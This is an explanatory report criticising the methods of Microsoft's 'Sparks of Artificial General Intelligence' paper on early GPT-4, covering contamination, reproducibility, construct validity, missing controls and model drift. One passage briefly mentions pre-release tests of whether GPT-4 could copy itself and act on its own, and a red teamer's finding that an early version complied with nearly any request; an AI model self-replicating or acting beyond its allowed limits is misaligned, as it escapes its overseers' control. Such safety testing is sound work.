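# Criticism of the Methods Behind Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" Paper

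## What did Microsoft's paper claim, and who criticised its methods?

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4" is a 155-page preprint that Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft posted online in March 2023, without prior review by other scientists. The team had spent months trying out GPT-4, a language model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI, before the public could use it. They concluded that the model was an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at about the human level. Objections began the next day. Some critics granted that GPT-4 was impressive but objected to how the team had tested it and how much they had read into its answers.

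### An early look at GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that calculates which word is likely to come next in a text. *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a June 2023 episode of the radio programme This American Life, explains the process. During training, the program receives a line of text with the last word missing and guesses the word. The training software then adjusts the program's internal numbers according to whether the guess was right, and repeats this with an enormous body of text. To write an answer, the trained program computes one word, adds it to the text and runs again on the result, until it has produced whole paragraphs. Nobody gives it rules for writing a recipe or a proof, which is why researchers can disagree about what is happening when it produces a good one.

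OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported that day. Users of Microsoft's new Bing search engine had already been using an early version without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on that version for five weeks, according to Fortune (2023).

Microsoft's researchers first saw GPT-4 in September 2022, according to This American Life, at a demonstration on the company's campus in Redmond, Washington. Someone typed in a question from a school biology exam. GPT-4 picked the right answer and explained it with a series of "because" statements, which puzzled Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, who had thought such systems only tracked correlations. A limited number of staff then got access after signing non-disclosure agreements, and a small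 group met every Friday to compare experiences. Bubeck later wrote on Twitter that the team had early access for its work on Bing and had used the opportunity to document what it saw. By that account, the study grew out of product work, which helps explain its form.

The model the team tested, early GPT-4 for short, was also not quite the one OpenAI later sold. It had not yet been fine-tuned, or trained further to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. Microsoft says the public system is less powerful. Both points come from a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times.

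### What the authors claimed

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence" and described it as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, quotes both phrases in a newsletter post. As support, the paper reports that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields without specially designed prompts.

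AGI has no agreed definition. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* uses the term for systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level, a definition reproduced in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here*. It takes its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The New York Times used a much more demanding shorthand for AGI, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Researchers have since tried to make the idea measurable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues, which separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it covers, and a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

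GPT-4 fell short of the paper's own definition of AGI, as Bubeck openly acknowledged. In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), in the month of publication, he explained that the model kept no memory between sessions, could not easily take in new concepts, and could not plan ahead. Planning and learning from experience are two of the three abilities in the definition. Bubeck accepted the interviewer's suggestion that this was AGI in lower case. The word "incomplete" makes the paper's claim more modest than the title suggests, but also harder to refute, because "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" does not specify how much can be missing before a system stops being an early AGI. Marcus raised this problem when he asked whether a pocket calculator or Siri might also qualify.

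### How the team tested the model

Machine-learning researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the correct one.

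Bubeck's team decided that benchmarks were unsuitable for testing GPT-4, mainly because of contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall alone. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, but BIG-Bench, a set of around 200 tests assembled by a Google-led effort in 2022, included a hidden code for detecting leaks. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 had memorized the code, suggesting that the usual tests were in its training data. Bubeck added that existing benchmarks were too easy for the model, that exams for people assume human traits such as day-to-day memory, and that creative work has no single right answer to score against.

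These are respectable reasons. Bean and colleagues also treat contamination as a serious threat, and they note that scores on GSM8K drop significantly when researchers substitute similar new questions. But without fixed tasks, a team also has no fixed scoring rule, so other laboratories can't check its results in the usual way.

In place of benchmarks the team made up its own tasks, and tried to choose things that nobody would have put on the internet. Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, a feature that appeared in Nature in 2023, speaks of dozens of diverse challenges. They asked GPT-4 for, among other things:

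- a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers;
- a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail;
- a drawing of a unicorn, in the form of computer code;
- a path through a virtual map, following written instructions;
- a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from age, sex, weight, height and blood tests;
- a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife in support of an electron's run for US president.

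"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" then presented the outputs and interpreted them. The outputs included failures. GPT-4 made elementary arithmetic mistakes, could not solve a Sudoku puzzle, and confidently placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. Bubeck said GPT-4 could handle Olympiad-level mathematics and still get a simple sum wrong.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges in its introduction that its approach is "subjective and informal" and may not meet the standards of scientific evaluation, as Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to the New York Times. The admission is commendably candid, but it does not strengthen the evidence. An informal method would probably have drawn much less criticism if the conclusion had been equally tentative.

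### Who objected, and where

Marcus was the first to criticise the paper, in his newsletter post the day after it came out. He called it a press release "masquerading as science" and complained mainly about secrecy. GPT-4 is a closed model, meaning that its developer does not release its weights (the internal numbers set by training), training data or design. Marcus argued that other scientists therefore could not seriously test the paper's claim.

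On 7 April 2023 the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who led research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed the paper on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in the episode *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023). Bender mainly objected that the paper never showed that its tests measure intelligence in a language model. She also told listeners that she had skimmed the paper rather than read all of it, which is a reason to be careful with her remarks on what it leaves out. Her main objection, though, concerns the paper's general design and does not depend on any one page.

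Later that month, Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) quoted Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ringer found "some interesting phenomena" in Microsoft's paper, followed by "really over-the-top claims", and worried that talk of high intelligence leads people to trust deeply flawed systems.

The dispute reached a general audience on 16 May, when the New York Times ran its article. In it, Sap also accused big companies of using the research paper format for public relations. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was also in the article, was milder. She said that GPT-4 was no doubt powerful, but that it was not clear its text came from anything like human reasoning, and that people readily see human qualities in complicated machines. In June, several researchers who had read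 the paper told This American Life that proving intelligence would take many kinds of experiments that nobody had yet done.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, criticised the paper later in the year in Eisenstein's feature. She argued that the experiments were not reproducible because outsiders did not know exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. In the same piece, Bubeck stood by the paper and called the unicorn drawing "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

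These objections appeared in a newsletter, a podcast, a newspaper and a magazine feature, where critics do not normally present data. None included a rival experiment on early GPT-4, because the critics had no access to it. Academic work came later and took a different approach. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) looked inside models of very different complexity, some as simple as a random projection, a mathematical operation that scrambles and compresses data without any learning. In every model they found internal patterns that could predict facts about the outside world. They argued that such patterns are no evidence of AGI in a large language model, since a random projection has them too and nobody considers it intelligent. This weakens one common argument for "sparks" of AGI, but it bears less directly on the work of Bubeck's team, whose evidence was GPT-4's output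 rather than its internal workings.

The two sides still disagreed in March 2025, when Bender publicly debated Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) gives an account of the debate. Bender argued that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to verify it must not be hidden. Bubeck argued that benchmarks do not reveal understanding, and that one can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes.

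### Three separate questions

Critics often made several complaints at once, and it helps to consider them separately because answering one does not settle the others.

Marcus and Mitchell's complaints about access concern whether anyone else can check the results. Reproducing an experiment means repeating the same procedure on the same model and getting the same result. Putting the same prompts to a different version of GPT-4 is a re-test. A re-test can be informative, but a different result may come from the model rather than from an error by the original team.

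Bender asks whether the outputs would show general intelligence even if the paper reported every one of them accurately. Her question is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can be perfectly reliable, giving the same results each time, and still lack construct validity. Marcus told Eisenstein that making a reliable test is easy and making a valid one is very hard. Psychologists have ways of checking for validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of them to AI. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should tend to rise and fall together (convergent validity). The scores should also be distinguishable from those on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

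Controls, which are comparison tests designed to rule out other explanations of a result, serve the same purpose. If a reasoning task also requires factual knowledge, for instance, Bean and colleagues advise testing the model on that knowledge separately, so that a gap in its knowledge is not mistaken for a failure to reason. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, so Bubeck's team was not alone in leaving the question open, although probably few of those articles based so large a claim on their benchmarks.

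Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, whose product its researchers were praising, and Sap's charge that the paper was public relations rests on that connection. A commercial interest can influence which outputs researchers choose to show, what they call them and when they publish. But it cannot make a genuine output false, and a paper by researchers with no stake in OpenAI would have faced the same questions about access and validity.

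## Can outsiders reproduce the results?

As far as published accounts show, outsiders never had the means to reproduce the experiments in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Repeating an experiment on a language model requires the same version of the model, the exact prompts and settings, the number of attempts behind each answer, and a scoring rule. Critics had some of the prompts but very little else. They could still run those prompts on the commercial version of GPT-4, so much of the argument is about what such a re-test can show.

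### The missing model

Mitchell's objection concerned both the version of GPT-4 and its training. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results without knowing which version was used, but a laboratory with access to a model can rerun an experiment without knowing how the model was trained. It then needs the training details to judge whether a good answer came from reasoning or from something similar in the training data.

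Bubeck's team could not have supplied those details. Bubeck said in the Microsoft Research podcast that the team did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used. With a version label and a date for each session, outsiders could have identified the model the team used, but they still could not have run it.

A few outsiders used GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test whether an early version could copy itself and act on its own, as Bender and Hanna discussed on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Nathan Labenz, who tested the model for harmful behaviour before release, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that an early version would do anything a user asked, with almost no refusals. Neither account shows that these testers had the same version as Bubeck's team.

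### Prompts, attempts and scoring

Outsiders had better access to the prompts than to the other materials they needed to reproduce the results. This American Life broadcast the wording of several, including the egg-stacking puzzle and a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. The unicorn prompt is only a few words long, but its follow-up is harder to copy because it requires edited code as well as a prompt. The researchers removed the horn from GPT-4's drawing code, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the code to a new session with a request to add a horn.

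Reproducing a result also depends on the model's settings, especially temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a high temperature, the same prompt can produce a different unicorn every time. Bubeck told Microsoft Research about typing the first unicorn request into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, but didn't mention the temperature. This American Life and Eisenstein don't report how many times the team ran each prompt. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether GPT-4 would usually produce the answer shown or produced it only once.

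The team often relied on its own judgement to score GPT-4's output. Bubeck thought GPT-4 had drawn the unicorn "beautifully", while Eisenstein found that the shapes only loosely captured the animal. Outsiders who repeat the drawing test therefore have no agreed standard for deciding whether the model passed. Some of the other tasks are easier to score because they have a right answer, such as a sum, a Sudoku or the cat story (John expects the cat in the basket, Mark in the box).

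### Marcus's argument from secrecy

Marcus went further than Mitchell and argued that secrecy put the paper's main claim beyond testing altogether. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI and Microsoft revealed nothing about GPT-4's design or its training data.
2. The paper's core claim is that GPT-4 has a form of general intelligence, which shows in abilities such as reasoning, creativity and deduction.
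3. To test this, scientists must find out whether the model can handle new cases, and without the training data they cannot tell which cases are new.
4. They therefore cannot seriously test the claim, and readers have to take it on trust.

OpenAI did not dispute the secrecy. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune that the main reason was competition. Even without seeing the training data, researchers can invent tasks that are unlikely to be in it, as Bubeck's team tried to do. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a unicorn online in TikZ, an obscure language for drawing diagrams. That is reasonable evidence that the task was new, though much weaker than a search of the data itself. Marcus passed on a warning from a colleague, Ernie Davis, that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a task may not stay new for long after someone tries it.

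So "cannot be tested" is too strong, though "cannot be tested conclusively" would be fair. Marcus is more persuasive on scientific credit. He wrote that Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret, but that nobody then owes it scientific credit for advances others can't examine. This argument holds even if outsiders can partly test GPT-4.

Eisenstein describes researchers' efforts to get around the secrecy by building small models that work like GPT-4 and training them on data chosen to exclude anything that would give away the test. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, hopes that explaining how a small model does something will help people imagine how the large ones work. Other researchers can reproduce such experiments, but the results can't show what early GPT-4 could do.

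### What a re-test can show

According to the New York Times article in Khaleej Times, outside experts could not verify the paper's claims because the team had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI fine-tuned it. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, a report on the model's risks, confirms that the versions differed. It compares answers from an early version with answers from the launch version. Hanna went through some of these pairs on the podcast and found that the launch version still answered some of the offensive requests, though often in milder terms. Her examples concern harmful content, so they do not show which version was better at reasoning.

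Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, but the New York Times reported no measurements with that statement, and outsiders cannot check a comparison with a model they don't have. If the statement is true, the paper is very hard to refute, because Bubeck's team can respond to any failure by the public GPT-4, such as stacking the eggs on the nail, by saying that its own version was stronger. Eisenstein reports that in August 2023 Konstantine Arkoudas, an AI researcher at the biotechnology firm Dyania Health, concluded from 21 challenges that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable of reasoning". Microsoft could give the same reply to him if he used a public version.

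If the public GPT-4 stacks the eggs correctly, the team's report becomes more believable, because a stronger model could presumably have done so too. But this is indirect evidence, since the result comes from a different model, whose later training may have included discussions of the puzzle.

The obvious reply to Mitchell and Marcus is that anyone could try the published prompts on the public model. Prompting Guide's *Drawing TiKZ Diagram* makes this easy by giving the unicorn prompt with code for sending it to GPT-4 and every setting filled in, including a temperature of 1. In *gpt-unicorn*, Dean (2023) had GPT-4 draw a unicorn every day and kept a public archive of the pictures. However, Dean requested SVG, a common web image format, whereas Bubeck had picked TikZ because hardly anyone draws pictures in it.

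Many readers probably concluded from the paper that the GPT-4 they could buy showed sparks of general intelligence. These re-tests provide direct evidence about that claim. They cannot confirm what happened in Microsoft's own sessions, and even their evidence about the public model may soon be out of date.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured how much the public model changed in three months. OpenAI offered dated versions of its models, called snapshots, through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. The researchers put the same questions, covering eight kinds of task, to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to 0.1 to minimize randomness in the answers. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results from the revised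 version of the paper.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that passes the tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answers an opinion-survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers questions that combine several facts, using a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
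| Answers US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Some of the largest changes had little to do with ability. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Without those marks, more of the programs worked than in March. Formatting also explains at least part of the low March score with the search tool, because GPT-4 could find a correct answer but give it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

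In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, objected to the first version of the study. They argued that Chen and colleagues had found a change in the model's behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model's capabilities come mostly from its initial training, they wrote, while its developer can change its behaviour cheaply by fine-tuning. The first version did not test whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed, and its 500 arithmetic questions all concerned prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always "composite" (not prime). They concluded that neither model was actually testing whether the numbers were prime.

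The revised study partly addresses this objection. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and a test of the cleaned-up code. The June GPT-4 did call almost every number composite, which gives a score of about 50 per cent when half the numbers are prime. But the March version classified most primes and most composites correctly. The results most likely disagree because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out short cuts, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most composites have a small factor. GPT-4 could reject 16,450 simply because it is even. Asking for step-by-step working raised the March score from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent, so the written steps probably contributed to its answers, but the test set contained many easy cases.

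Neither side showed that GPT-4 had become better or worse overall, which Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* was very difficult to say. But both sides found that the same prompt could get a very different response three months later. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in slides from October that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same abilities. This makes Bubeck's examples hard to re-test, because an old prompt may fail just because of its wording, and rewording it changes the test.

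On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, yet 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Individual answers can therefore change while the average stays fairly steady, and Bubeck's team offered mostly individual answers. The study compared two public versions, so it can't measure how much either differs from early GPT-4.

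Chen and colleagues had released their prompts, the models' answers and their code, which allowed Narayanan and Kapoor to find the flaw in the prime-number test. They thanked the researchers for making the work easy to reproduce. Critics of Microsoft's paper could not examine early GPT-4 in that way.

Changing models are still a problem for researchers, because a provider can switch the model behind a name without notifying the user's software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

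### Which versions of GPT-4 remain

By late 2026, even the public GPT-4 of 2023 was almost entirely unavailable. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. It scheduled the June 2023 snapshot to shut down on 23 October, along with the last of the GPT-4 Turbo models and the first GPT-4o. None of them appeared among the upcoming shutdowns listed in November, which suggests that the October shutdown went ahead. The name "gpt-4", which the Prompting Guide code uses, had come to refer to the June 2023 snapshot and was due to stop working when that snapshot shut down.

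Only later models with similar names remain on the API. Two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, stay available until 14 January 2027. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT, its consumer product, on 13 February 2026. Developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity privately with OpenAI's sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but critics cannot count on getting it.

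Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, which made reproducible research hard. But the March 2023 version lasted three years, long enough for many re-tests. A researcher who doubts one of Chen and colleagues' results can still check the stored answers, even without the model. Complete records of Microsoft's sessions, with every prompt, setting and attempt, would be just as useful for checking the results in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence."

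### What peer review could have fixed

Marcus called the paper's claims "unreviewed and unreviewable" and predicted that its AGI claim would never pass serious peer review. Bender also noted the lack of review. The paper was still a preprint when Eisenstein wrote about it later in 2023.

Reviewers could have asked for changes that would have improved the paper, so calling it "unreviewable" goes too far. They could have asked Bubeck's team to state the temperature setting, report how many times it ran each prompt, and fix a scoring rule before looking at the answers. They could also have insisted on a more cautious title. The team could have done all this, and it would have made re-tests on public versions of GPT-4 more informative.

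Peer reviewers could not have done much to open the model to outside scrutiny. They rarely rerun experiments, and they would have needed access that only OpenAI or Microsoft could give. They could not have made the team disclose training data it did not have, or made OpenAI keep the tested version running. Even after peer review, readers would still have had to trust Microsoft's account of what early GPT-4 wrote.

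Papers can also be corrected without peer review. The study by Chen and colleagues was also an unreviewed preprint when Narayanan and Kapoor found the fault in its prime-number test, and the team dealt with the problem in a revision.

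## Do the reported examples support the claim of general intelligence?

The examples in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" are good evidence that early GPT-4 could produce an unusually wide range of impressive work, but weaker evidence of how it did so or how often. The claim of general intelligence depends on both. Even a complete record of Microsoft's sessions would not settle how to interpret the answers.

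### The unicorn test

Bubeck described GPT-4's repair of its own unicorn drawing as "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. The researchers had heavily edited the drawing's code and deleted the horn. They requested the repair in a new session, so the model had no access to its earlier version.

According to Eisenstein, Bubeck argued that GPT-4 needed some concept of the animal's anatomy. It had to identify which part of the code drew the head, then change the code to put a horn in the right place and at the right angle. Drawing code consists largely of shapes and coordinates, so the model had to connect numbers with parts of a body.

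Asking GPT-4 to repair an edited drawing of a unicorn was a better test than asking it to draw one. GPT-4 might have remembered a unicorn drawing from its training data, but the edited version had probably never been posted online. Several other explanations for the successful repair remain possible, and each needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 had seen similar code for horned animals | Describe an invented creature and ask for a missing part that no real or mythical animal has |
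| Comments or names in the code gave away which shape was the head | Delete all comments and give the shapes meaningless names |
| GPT-4 followed a rule of thumb, such as "put a triangle on the highest circle" | Lower the head as if the animal were grazing, and put a sun above it |
| GPT-4 was lucky | Repeat the test with many edited drawings and report every result |
| Viewers who expected a unicorn judged the picture generously | Mix in drawings with the horn in random places and show them to people who don't know what the test is about |

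Eisenstein's account mentions none of these controls. The last one is easy to underrate. Mitchell told Eisenstein that interacting with a program and forming impressions of it is "clearly not a robust way to evaluate it". ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by responding to keywords, impressed some of its users.

If early GPT-4 had passed all five controls, it would be fair to call what it did with the drawing "reasoning". A claim of general intelligence would need similar evidence from many other kinds of task. Bubeck's team did report success on a wide range of tasks, which is some evidence for the claim, because a lucky guess or a stray comment in the code can't also explain success at rhyming proofs, medical programs and map reading. Memorized training data might explain all of these, so contamination is the most serious rival explanation.

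### How many attempts?

A hypothetical model that draws an acceptable unicorn 30 per cent of the time has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row. A researcher who asks five times therefore has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one acceptable unicorn, and one who asks ten times has a 97 per cent chance. Readers shown only that one drawing cannot distinguish this model from one that succeeds every time, although this model would get all five right in only about one of every 400 sets of five attempts.

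Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Bubeck's team cherry-picked its examples, and the paper lists several areas where GPT-4 consistently failed. However, GPT-4's success rate on most of the tasks is still unknown. As Hanna noted on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, OpenAI described the examples in its GPT-4 system card as cherry-picked. That label warns readers, but reporting how many attempts succeeded would help them more.

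How much the success rate matters depends on the task. A single correct proof of a new theorem would be remarkable even after 50 failures, because hardly anyone produces one by luck. Drawing a rough unicorn is less demanding, so the success rate matters more. Pavlick told Eisenstein that if a system does the right thing 80 per cent of the time and something bizarre the other 20, she is not sure she would call that "knowing" or "understanding".

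### New to the researchers or new to the model?

Marcus complained that OpenAI's secrecy prevented anyone from checking what was in GPT-4's training data. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how they got some evidence without that data by using Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and dates every problem. Horace He had pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different parts of that year. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September.

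Easy problems do not become hard within a week, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation. When Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one, even though it had no internet access.

These tests used contest problems, so they do not show that GPT-4 had memorized anything in Microsoft's paper, but they do show that a good score on old questions can be very misleading. They also tested a 2023 model. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests in 2024.

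OpenAI checked its own benchmarks for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method superficial because it would miss a copy of the question with different names and numbers.

All this supports Bubeck's decision to avoid well-known benchmarks, but it does not establish that the replacements were new to GPT-4. A task can be new to its inventor and still closely resemble material in the training data. For one programming exercise, the team asked for an optimizer (a procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training) that, according to the paper, "does not exist in the literature or on the internet". At least one reader publicly asked how the team could know this.

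The team tested GPT-4 on 100 programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions. Users had posted them after 8 October 2022, when the main phase of GPT-4's training was over. These dates are better evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the problems than a researcher's hunch would be, although users may post interview questions long after companies begin asking them.

There was no such date for the unicorn. Even if Bubeck was right that nobody had drawn one in TikZ, the training data could have included TikZ drawings of other things, unicorns in other formats and many written descriptions of unicorns. Narayanan and Kapoor describe memorization as a spectrum, in which a model that has seen something close to a problem can solve it with shallower reasoning. Bubeck's supporters can fairly reply that turning descriptions into coordinates is not copying, and that people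 also reason by recombining what they remember. The useful question is then how far GPT-4 had to go beyond its training data, which only someone with access to that data can answer.

Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that it is still very hard to tell whether a model reasoned its way to a scientific result or reproduced someone else's work, because the training data and the record of the interaction are hidden. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher at New York University, advised Eisenstein's readers to invent tests "that look unlike anything on the Internet" and even then to treat the results with caution.

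### What the tests measure

Bender's objection about construct validity would apply even if every task had been new. On the podcast she compared the paper's tests with the bar exam, which lawyers take before they can practise. The exam checks whether a person can gather the knowledge that legal work requires, even though it may be a poor guide to who will be a good lawyer. She said nobody has shown that a language model's result corresponds to anything valuable.

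Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, explains why a test that works for people can fail for machines. Examiners assume that a person cannot have memorized vast collections of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers correctly can apply the same understanding to a new situation. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. To support a claim of general intelligence with the unicorn example, Bubeck's team would have had to show that a model that can restore the horn in a drawing can usually do other tasks that require the same grasp of space and anatomy.

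Bender also objected to the source of the paper's definition of intelligence, a statement with 52 signatories published in the Wall Street Journal on 13 December 1994. Linda Gottfredson later republished it as an editorial, *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. The statement was a response to the public argument over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about IQ and social inequality. Bender said she had hoped to find psychologists distancing themselves from the book, but found a defence of IQ testing, including the statements that the tests are not biased against Black Americans and that average scores differ between racial groups. She called this racism and argued that an IQ test largely measures how comfortable a child is with the way white middle-class families talk.

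Researchers can use the paper's definition, which emphasizes reasoning, planning and learning from experience, without accepting those statements about race. It was still an odd choice, because the signatories were defending a way of ranking people and their statement offers no method for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. Bender was a little unfair when she said that the team had not defined intelligence, since it had adopted a definition. But the team did not argue for a connection between that definition and examples such as the unicorn and the eggs. According to Bender, the paper acknowledges that a more robust definition might be needed.

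### Changing the question

One way to test whether a right answer reflects real ability is to change the question so that the old answer becomes wrong. Mitchell tried a variant of a physical-reasoning test that the Microsoft team had presented as evidence of general intelligence, and reported that GPT-4 "failed badly". However, one failure is no stronger evidence than one success, and outsiders could not try the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had used. Mitchell had also confused the older ChatGPT by rewriting a business-school exam question, but when a commenter on AI Snake Oil gave GPT-4 her version several times, it answered correctly every time.

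Microsoft's paper credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced level" of theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have beliefs different from one's own, based on ten examples. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) studied this ability by systematically varying the questions. The title refers to a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. Sap, who criticised Microsoft's paper in the New York Times, co-wrote the study.

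Some of the researchers' tests used stories like the one about Mark, John and the cat, in which a character returns with a false belief about where an object is. The public GPT-4 of March 2023 answered 97.5 per cent of the questions about that belief correctly. It scored zero when the researchers made the containers transparent, so that the returning character could see where the object was. It also scored zero when the object was on a container instead of inside it. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on the same two variations. GPT-4 seems to have learned the pattern of the classic story so well that it gave the classic answer even when the story no longer supported it.

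GPT-4 could cope with some changes, scoring 83.3 per cent when another character told the absent one about the move. The percentages are rough because this part of the test had only 73 examples across all the variations, and Shapira and colleagues accept that asking for step-by-step reasoning might have raised the low scores. They go too far in arguing that a model which fails one theory-of-mind task lacks the ability in general, since many adults would fail by that standard. But they had strong grounds for saying that the Microsoft team had generalized too much from ten examples. The experiment is now old, and its scores don't show what current models can do.

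As a different kind of control, Altmeyer and colleagues fitted a probe to a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements from the US Federal Reserve. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something, in this case inflation, from a model's internal numbers. The probe worked to some extent. To test whether this showed that the model understood the economy, they wrote sentences about birds in the style of a central bank, such as a warning that falling dove numbers could lead to "dovelation". Compared with its predictions for random noise, the probe predicted higher inflation when the sentences described growing bird populations and lower inflation when they described shrinking ones. The effect was only somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

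The probe was apparently responding to the language of rising and falling, whatever the subject. The probe may be partly at fault, because the researchers fitted it only to Federal Reserve text and never trained it to exclude text about birds. They were also mainly criticizing a different paper, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark claimed to have found maps of the world inside language models. But their general rule does apply to Bubeck's team. They want researchers to start from the mundane explanation, that a model is combining qualities of its training data, and to claim signs of AGI only after a test that could have confirmed that explanation instead. For the unicorn example, researchers could give GPT-4 the code for a teapot and say that it is a unicorn without a horn. If the model added a neat horn near the spout, its success with the real unicorn would be less impressive.

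### How researchers test models now

Mitchell set out a fuller method in a lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Psychologists who study babies and animals cannot simply ask their subjects how they think, and she recommends that AI researchers borrow their habits:

- watch for the tendency to see human qualities in machines;
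- doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design controls for the alternatives;
- vary the test items;
- investigate how the system arrives at its answers;
- distinguish a missing ability from a failure with some other cause, such as poor eyesight;
- analyse errors, and publish negative results.

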